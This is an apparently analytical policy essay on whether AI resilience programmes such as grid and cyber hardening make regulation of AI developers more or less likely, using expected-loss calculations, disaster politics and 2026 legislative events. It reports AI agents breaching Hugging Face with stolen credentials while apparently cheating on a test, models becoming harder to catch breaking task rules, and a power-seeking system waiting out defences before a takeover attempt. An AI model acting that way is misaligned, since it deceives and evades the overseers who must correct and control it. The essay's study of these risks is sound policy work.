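Suppose two officials oppose licences for AI developers, and both cite a programme that has secured the power grid. One supported licences until the programme succeeded, so her change of mind is risk compensation. The other has always opposed licences and would have found a different argument if the grid were still vulnerable. The officials might give identical speeches, but they would react differently to new evidence.

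| New evidence | Official who changed her mind | Official who always opposed licences |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that the grid is still vulnerable | Supports licences again | Still opposes them |
| Cyberdefences improve but biological defences do not | Opposes licences only for cyber risks | Opposes licences for both |
| A new model can defeat the defences | Wants licences at least until the defences catch up | Still opposes them |

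Officials, like developers, could also name in advance the defences they were waiting for.

So far, the American record looks more like a prior preference for light regulation than like risk compensation. The administration already held this preference in July 2025, eleven months before it ordered stronger cyberdefences, and has kept giving much the same reasons. Officials might have been counting on the defences they proposed in the Action Plan, but their main stated reason was the race for dominance. The June 2026 order suggests that they do respond somewhat to danger, though only with voluntary measures.

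The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities, due around the beginning of February 2027, could provide better evidence. Recommending lighter rules only where tests had shown that defences worked would suggest risk compensation. Recommending no new rules for any danger, even those with no working defences, would suggest a prior preference for lighter rules.

Resilience could still affect the law even if most politicians never changed their minds. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 45 would always vote against licences, 40 would always vote for them, and 15 would vote for them only if society's defences were poor. With poor defences, licences would pass by 55 votes to 45. If a resilience programme convinced the 15 that the defences were good, licences would fail by 60 to 40.

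## Fewer small disasters and unchanged takeover risk

Even if those 15 legislators are right about society's defences, they could make the world more dangerous by allowing faster AI development, which could make takeover more likely even as ordinary harms decline. Good defences could also prevent the small disasters that would otherwise prompt rules for AI developers.

### A calculation with two hazards

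Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use of AI, such as fraud and cyberattacks, from malfunctions, which include humans losing control of an AI system. Suppose misuse has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of 10, in arbitrary units, and takeover has a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The expected losses are 0.5 a year from misuse and 10 from takeover. If hardening halves the chance of a loss from misuse, the expected loss falls by 0.25 a year.

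Suppose AI development speeds up in response, and this raises the chance of takeover from 1 to 1.025 per cent a year. That is a relative rise of only 2.5 per cent, but it adds 0.25 to the expected loss, which cancels the whole saving and makes the offset 1. If the extra speed raised the risk of misuse by the same proportion, the break-even point would fall only from 2.5 to 2.4 per cent.

People would probably notice the fall in misuse, because they can count scams and break-ins. They could not detect such a small rise in takeover risk, so the programme would look like a success. Levees can also hide a growing danger, but rivers flood often enough for engineers to estimate it.

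The result depends heavily on how likely takeover is. If the chance is 0.1 per cent a year, the expected loss from takeover is 1, and that chance would have to rise by 25 per cent to cancel the saving. Someone who thinks takeover is practically impossible has little reason to worry about this mismatch.

It also depends on the assumption that hardening does nothing against takeover, which is probably too pessimistic. A misaligned system might need to break into computers, steal money or obtain dangerous DNA before it could seize control, and hardening can make each of these harder. Suppose hardening directly removes a share h of the takeover risk. With a starting risk of 1 per cent, faster development cancels all the benefit if it raises the remaining risk by a proportion r, where:

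10 × (1 − h) × (1 + r) = 10 + 0.25

| Takeover risk that hardening removes directly (h) | Break-even rise (r) if the risk starts at 1% a year | Break-even rise (r) if the risk starts at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 26% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 32% |
| 10% | 14% | 39% |
| 25% | 37% | 67% |

A programme that cut a 1 per cent takeover risk by a tenth would save 1 a year, four times what it saved on misuse. Even a modest effect on takeover risk could therefore matter more than all the programme's intended benefits.

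The breach of Hugging Face is weak evidence that hardening can help. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* reports that OpenAI's models got in with stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, but that Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion. But the models were apparently trying to cheat on a test. A more capable system that wanted to seize control would have more reason to stay hidden, and nobody knows which row of the table would apply to it.

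### How disasters lead to rules

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that draws attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. The events could also mobilize interest groups, some trying to widen the debate and others to contain it.

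More debate does not always bring new rules. Birkland's book *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some disasters change policy. A later review, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, stresses that the effects of focusing events vary over time and across fields.

Nuclear power is a well-documented example. In April 1986 an explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments adopted two binding conventions, on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and on providing help after them. They could act quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts to draft a treaty and the standing to bring Cold War rivals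 together. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same severity rating, but the international response was only a non-binding plan.

An earlier accident is more encouraging for supporters of resilience, because hardening limited the harm and the accident still drew a strong response. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The building around it kept in most of the radioactive material, and there were no immediate deaths. About 140,000 people still left the area, the US regulator made major reforms to operator training and emergency planning, and the industry created its own body to inspect plants.

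### What a lost warning could cost

Suppose each loss from misuse has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a law that halves the risk of takeover from the following year onward. Over ten years, the chance of getting the law is 9.6 per cent without hardening and 4.9 per cent with it. By preventing or delaying the law, hardening adds about 1.1 to expected losses from takeover, but it reduces losses from misuse by 2.5, so the offset is a little over 0.4. If each loss had a 50 per cent chance of leading to the law, the offset would be about 1.

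In this example, legislators fail to act because no small disaster prompts them to, not because they feel safer. Developers do not speed up, so a promise to keep to their current pace would not solve the problem.

Hardening could also do harm by delaying warnings. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that early warnings are preferable, other things equal, because weaker systems are easier to control and people have longer to respond. He also expects fewer warnings as AI systems become more capable, whether or not anyone has made them safer. A system that understood its situation might avoid a takeover attempt that was likely to fail, and hardening would give it another reason to wait. A year without incidents could then mean either that the defences had worked or that the danger had become harder to detect.

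Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act on AI too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Preventing small disasters would make this choice harder because it removes some of the evidence policymakers are waiting for.

### Whether small disasters would teach the right lesson

The calculation assumes that a disaster caused by misuse could lead to a law against takeover. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that favours halting frontier development, gives reasons to doubt this. It argues that a warning must meet several conditions to be effective, including arriving in time, clearly involving AI, shocking people and turning them against further AI development.

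An AI-assisted pandemic would probably fail the last two. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that someone had used an AI model to design a virus could be even harder. Governments would also want AI to help develop treatments, so they might speed up its development. The post warns that a disaster may lead to spending on resilience instead of limits on AI. Even that spending is uncertain. COVID-19 caused at least 15 million extra deaths, yet according to the post, societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

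Cyberattacks would be easier to connect to AI, but the public response may depend more on how much an attack inconveniences people than on how technically serious it is. A 2015 attack cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security field. A 2021 attack on the US Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but it caused fuel shortages and panic buying and prompted a White House response. Good backups at hospitals and utilities would prevent much of this disruption, and therefore much of the political reaction.

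Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She imagines a misaligned AI system killing several thousand intensive-care patients in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. In her view, a disaster works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean and what to do next. If she is right, society would lose less by preventing small disasters than the calculation suggests, because it would have learned nothing from most of them.

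A disaster might also leave developers racing as hard as before. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every developer, whoever caused it. Suppose that, before counting this risk, winning is worth 50 and losing is worth 0. Whichever system comes first has a 10 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm to each developer, so winning is worth 40 on average and losing −10. If an accident convinces the developers that the harm would be 200, winning is worth 30 and losing −20. The gap is still 50, so neither has more reason to slow down. If each thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the accident gives it more reason to win.

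This result assumes that somebody will build the system regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can avoid the danger by holding back together, and a greater danger makes that easier. But *Strategic Preemption* allows that accidents could slow the race if they lead to new liability rules or agreements to share the winner's gains. On that view, preventing a small disaster has a downside only if the disaster would have led to such changes.

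### Near misses in 2026

A resilient society may not need disasters as warnings if it detects failed attacks and publishes what happened. An alarm that catches an intruder helps more with this than a patch that closes a flaw before anyone tries to exploit it, because the patch leaves no attack to report. In the earlier example, if every loss that hardening prevents became a published near miss with a 10 per cent chance of leading to the law, the offset would fall from a little over 0.4 to about 0.2.

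The AI incidents of 2026 did limited damage, so the political reaction to them is a useful test of this idea. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026)). According to HotHardware, the bill would require developers to be able to switch off their most capable systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Defying an emergency order could cost them up to $20 million a day. The bill would cover only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned at least $500 million a year.

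More proposals followed in September. Another bipartisan House bill would set security standards for companies (Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026)). Three state legislators who had written AI safety laws published an open letter calling the breach "a warning shot to us all" and urging developers to agree on a pace of development that outsiders could verify (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). Senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026)).

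Senate negotiators were also working on a broader bill. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

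These events support the claim that near misses can get politicians' attention. They may also have warned of takeover better than a costlier wave of fraud would have, because they involved AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. The first House bill directly addressed shutting down such systems.

The evidence that near misses produce binding rules is much weaker. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the broader bill the following week. A day later, they were disagreeing about how far it should go (Gold, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026), and by the end of the month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Congress's first major action after the November elections was a Senate vote to speed up energy projects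 and make data centres pay for their power (Associated Press, *Senate Approves Bill to Speed Up Permitting Reviews*, 2026). Voters' anger about electricity prices had helped elect critics of data centres, so those prices may have influenced the Senate more than the near misses did.

The proposals also had causes other than the incidents. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites reporting that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher was the main motivation for the Senate talks. Nobody can say whether a more harmful incident would have produced a law.

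Near misses are also easy to dismiss. A reader's comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern's point that when nothing bad happens, some people see an "easily patched minor bug" where others see a warning. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in September.

The public may never hear about some near misses. FedScoop describes a letter in which ten House members complained that OpenAI had been unaware of the Hugging Face breach for about a week, and that society could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by AI companies. OpenAI also did not disclose the German wiki incident. A resilience programme could preserve more warnings by funding attack detection as well as patches, and by requiring organisations that receive its help to report attempted attacks.

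### The objection to leaving people exposed

Even if small disasters can lead to useful laws, society shouldn't put up with more of them for that reason. Elmore says people on her side often tell her that they "have to hope for warning shots", which she considers callous because the point of their work is to prevent disasters. Deliberately withholding protection would be worse, because it would use the people left at risk to teach others a lesson. An example would be a fire chief who left smoke alarms out of a block of flats so that a fire would persuade the city to pass a stricter building code.

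*Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the blog The Real AI, imagines telling the public that experts knew people were at risk but thought them too stupid to understand until some had died. It argues that less harmful incidents and open letters can draw enough attention to the problem, and that politicians have a personal reason to act because an AI catastrophe could kill them too. It also points out that governments seem to have understood the destructive power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. A commenter disagreed, arguing that most people change their beliefs only after something visceral, but thought realistic fictional scenarios could have the same effect as a disaster.

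Someone who cares only about expected losses might still accept the exposure if takeover were likely enough and disasters reliably led to good laws. In the example with a 20 per cent chance of a law, withholding the defences would increase expected losses from misuse by 2.5 and reduce those from takeover by 1.1. If the chance of a law were above about 50 per cent, withholding them would appear worthwhile, but only if nothing less harmful could produce the same law. Testers could instead break into a water utility with its permission and show legislators how they did it, without cutting off anyone's supply.

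## Resilience as a source of state capacity and support for regulation

A government that pays testers to break into water utilities also learns how AI models attack computers, and it employs people who understand the danger. The argument that resilience leads to more control over developers is based on this knowledge and staff.

Suppose a government programme helps water utilities resist AI-assisted attacks. It hires fifty engineers, and the utilities report every attempted attack to them. After two years, the engineers can tell which AI models the attackers use most. The legislature has also given the programme power to demand records from utilities, and could extend that power to AI developers. The utilities, tired of paying to clean up after attacks, lobby for limits on the models used in them. The government now has expertise, evidence, a legal power and political allies, which is most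 of what it would need to regulate developers.

This can fail if the engineers leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies, or if the utilities ask for more money instead of limits.

A programme could both encourage riskier development and lead to regulation. In the earlier patching example, losses should have fallen from 100 to 60, but riskier development left them at 80, an offset of 0.5. Suppose the programme also creates a one-in-three chance of a law that brings losses down to 50. Expected losses are then 70, and the offset is 0.25. If the law were certain to pass, the offset would be −0.25.

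### Policy feedback

Political scientists call a programme's effect on later politics "policy feedback". Paul Pierson explained in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) that a programme can give people resources and reasons to defend it and change what they believe about government.

Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) describes how Social Security, the American public pension, helped make older people one of the most politically active groups in the country. The pension gave them a steady income and a reason to follow politics. Richer people usually participate more in politics, but older people on low incomes were especially likely to contact officials about Social Security because they depended on it most.

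Older Americans might have become more politically active anyway, so a lottery provides better evidence of cause. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and drew names at random to decide who could apply. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that Medicaid raised turnout in that November's presidential election by about 7 per cent, but found no increase in later elections up to 2010.

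A programme can also turn people against later ones. Theda Skocpol argued in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992) that politicians had used pensions for Civil War veterans to reward their supporters, and that reformers who remembered the corruption were reluctant to back pensions for everyone.

AI resilience is less likely than a pension to mobilise voters, because measures such as patching a power grid don't give people a monthly payment. Any political support these measures generate would probably come from the agencies that run the programmes and the organisations that would otherwise pay for the damage.

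### How insurers came to support safety rules

American fire insurers had good reason to want fewer fires, because they paid for much of the damage. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of them. The surviving insurers supported laboratories that tested electrical equipment, and in 1896 they helped found the National Fire Protection Association, which wrote standards for sprinklers. After a fire destroyed much of central Baltimore in 1904, the insurers' trade association sent engineers to inspect other cities, and in 1905 it published a model building code that many cities wrote into law. The trade association later graded cities' fire defences, and insurers used the grades to set premiums, so residents paid more in cities that neglected fire safety.

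Cities can pass such laws without insurers. London required brick or stone houses after the fire of 1666, before anyone sold fire insurance there. The American insurers added engineers, records of what had burned, and a lasting financial interest in strict rules.

Car insurers did more to defend vehicle standards than to create them. They founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, but the federal law of 1966 that authorised the standards owed more to public anger about dangerous cars. In 1969 William Haddon, the first head of the federal road safety agency, became the institute's president and turned it towards research on vehicles. The institute later ran its own crash tests and published the results, which put pressure on carmakers to make improvements that no rule required.

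In the 1980s, car insurers, an organised group with money at stake, helped a safety rule survive a hostile administration. The Reagan administration cancelled a rule in 1981 that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The insurer State Farm and others sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified the cancellation. The government issued a new rule the following year, and Congress later required airbags in all new cars.

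### Civil defence and the limits of expertise

American civil defence produced experts but gave them no power over nuclear weapons. After the Berlin crisis of 1961, Congress approved more than $200 million for Kennedy's shelter programme, and federal officials surveyed buildings and trained local staff. Neither the officials nor the staff had a say in how many nuclear weapons the country built, and the arms control treaties came from diplomats and presidents.

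By 1977 the programme's yearly budget had also fallen by more than half. The government merged the work into a general emergency agency in 1979, and Congress repealed the civil defence law in 1994. There was no large industry that, like the insurers, expected to save money if the danger fell.

### What public AI testing institutes can do

The nearest AI equivalents to the insurers' crash-test laboratory are government institutes that test models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When the government gave AISI its present name in February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* described the institute's job as building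 scientific evidence for policymakers.

AISI cannot order a developer to change or delay a model, so it depends on persuasion. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have published vulnerabilities AISI found in their recent models, and that AISI advises regulators and works with Britain's cybersecurity agency.

The American equivalent began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Transformer includes a government loan, for a total of about $15 million this year, and says AISI has almost six times as much. These comparisons put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million.

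CAISSI has had little visible effect on decisions. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to act on CAISSI's findings. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISSI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but presidential advisers and business leaders had more influence on the outcome.

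CAISI's independence also looks weak. In April the White House removed a new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people quoted in the story thought closer ties to the president might bring more money and prominence, while others feared that officials would soften the findings to please the industry. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles, publishes the results and sets binding standards.

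CAISI's supporters in Congress see it as a basis for regulation. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, called its evaluations "essential in creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators" (MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). A House committee unanimously approved his bill to make CAISI permanent with $20 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Obernolte thought the right figure was closer to $100 million and cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that the work was urgent. In this case, an incident created support for testing that had not yet led to any rule.

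### Whether British testing has led to rules

AISI's work has contributed to the debate in Britain but not yet to a binding rule on developers. AISI found that as models become more capable, they could become harder to catch breaking the rules of a task. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says that such behaviour, together with rapid progress, has fuelled calls for developers to slow down. In September, an MP introduced a bill to ban superintelligent systems, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, not AISI. Britain still has no comprehensive AI law, and the bill has little chance of passing without the government's support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

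A more promising route is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised amendments to cover AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that these would include reporting of serious incidents and near misses. It also reports that officials using frontier AI had already found more than 400 flaws in public computer systems. If the amendments pass, a resilience law will give regulators some of the evidence they need.

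But the duty might fall on the wrong organisations. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out that it might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims. She told ITPro that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

### Who produced the American state laws

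California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The table's Illinois rules come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, its California deadlines from Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, and its comparison of audits from WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

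| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline for a report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None required | Once, when the developer becomes large enough | Every year from 2028 |
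| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws lets officials stop a release because a model is too dangerous. Even the Illinois audit checks mainly whether a developer has followed the law and its own safety framework. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a group that helped shape the Illinois law, told WTOP News that a developer could pass the audit and still have "a risky thing to have out in the world".

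Resilience bodies do not seem to have been behind these laws. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as the sources of the state's bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the bill, while the trade group TechNet objected to the audits. One of the bill's sponsors cited an attack on a water utility and Anthropic's warning about Mythos.

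According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the amount of computing power that brings a developer under the Illinois law matches the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The threshold has outlasted the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. This is a small example of policy feedback, though the order was a general AI policy and not a resilience programme.

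California and Illinois both assigned AI incident reports to agencies that already handled disasters, so neither state had to build a new office. The Illinois law also gives its agency money, data and a regular opportunity to ask for stricter rules. The agency can charge developers for the cost of administering the law, and each year, starting by January 2029, it must report on the incidents it has reviewed and recommend any changes to the law.

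However, the agency may not receive much data. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counted losing control of a model as a critical incident only if somebody died or was hurt. Other harm counted only if it came from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer could count only if this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under these definitions, OpenAI might not have had to report the breach of Hugging Face.

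### The European Commission's powers

In the European Union, the law came before the expertise. The Commission set up its AI Office to carry out the AI Act, so the Office cannot have caused the Act. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 per cent is $600 million, or 200 times the highest penalty for a violation in Illinois.

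The Office had few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

The agents' attacks on outside companies then tested how far the powers reach. On the advice of a panel of scientists, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside testing and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Public expertise thus directly prompted the use of a legal power. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model still in testing, but a Commission official replied that it does if the model escapes and affects the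 EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had so far found no breach and imposed no penalty.

### Dependence on developers for access

Critics can object that a testing institute will avoid offending companies that could shut it out. AISI's experience in 2026 supports the concern about losing access, although the pressure came from a government. In September, news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI wrote that month that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By 12 October, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other recent models. But Narayan told reporters that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

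A legal right to information helps regulators but is not enough on its own. In November the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also told journalists that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

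Resilience programmes can reduce this dependence because they collect evidence from the organisations that AI systems attack. Hugging Face, for example, detected its intruder before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A government that required hospitals and utilities to report attacks would have some evidence even if every developer refused to cooperate. The government would still need access to the models to learn what an unreleased system could do.

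### Supporters of defence who do not want limits

Many people who want more spending on defence do not want to restrict developers. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, welcomed the British plans but told Infosecurity Magazine that national resilience "isn't about imposing heavy-handed regulation". OpenAI has asked for more money for CAISSI. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supports CAISSI too, but told Congress that its standards would help AI spread to more industries (MeriTalk).

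Whether a group supports limits on AI developers probably depends on whether it pays for the damage. Suppose an insurer has collected $100 million in premiums to cover hospitals against cyberattacks and expects $80 million in claims. A rule for AI developers that halved the attacks would save the insurer $40 million that year. A security company that sells the same hospitals $100 million of monitoring would save nothing and might lose customers. Competition would shrink the insurer's gain by bringing premiums down, but the insurer would still have less reason than the security company to oppose the rule.

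The pattern does not always hold. An executive at Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to computer systems, called for lawmakers to consider, as part of the British bill, switches that could shut down rogue AI agents. But a government that wants resilience to build support for regulation should not rely on the companies that sell protection. It could instead make insurers or utilities bear more of the losses, and give them incident data that shows what caused those losses.

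### Signs that capacity is turning into regulation

A larger budget or more tests would be weak evidence, since governments and developers can ignore the results. Better signs would be:

- An official with legal power delays or restricts a model and cites a public institute's findings as the reason.
- A law gives AISI or CAISSI access to unreleased models, in place of voluntary agreements.
- Britain's duty to report AI incidents covers developers as well as hospitals and utilities.
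- The Illinois emergency agency recommends stricter rules, and legislators adopt them.
- Insurers or utilities that have received help with their defences campaign for limits on developers, and not only for more help.
- An institute keeps its funding and its freedom to publish after it embarrasses the government or a large developer.
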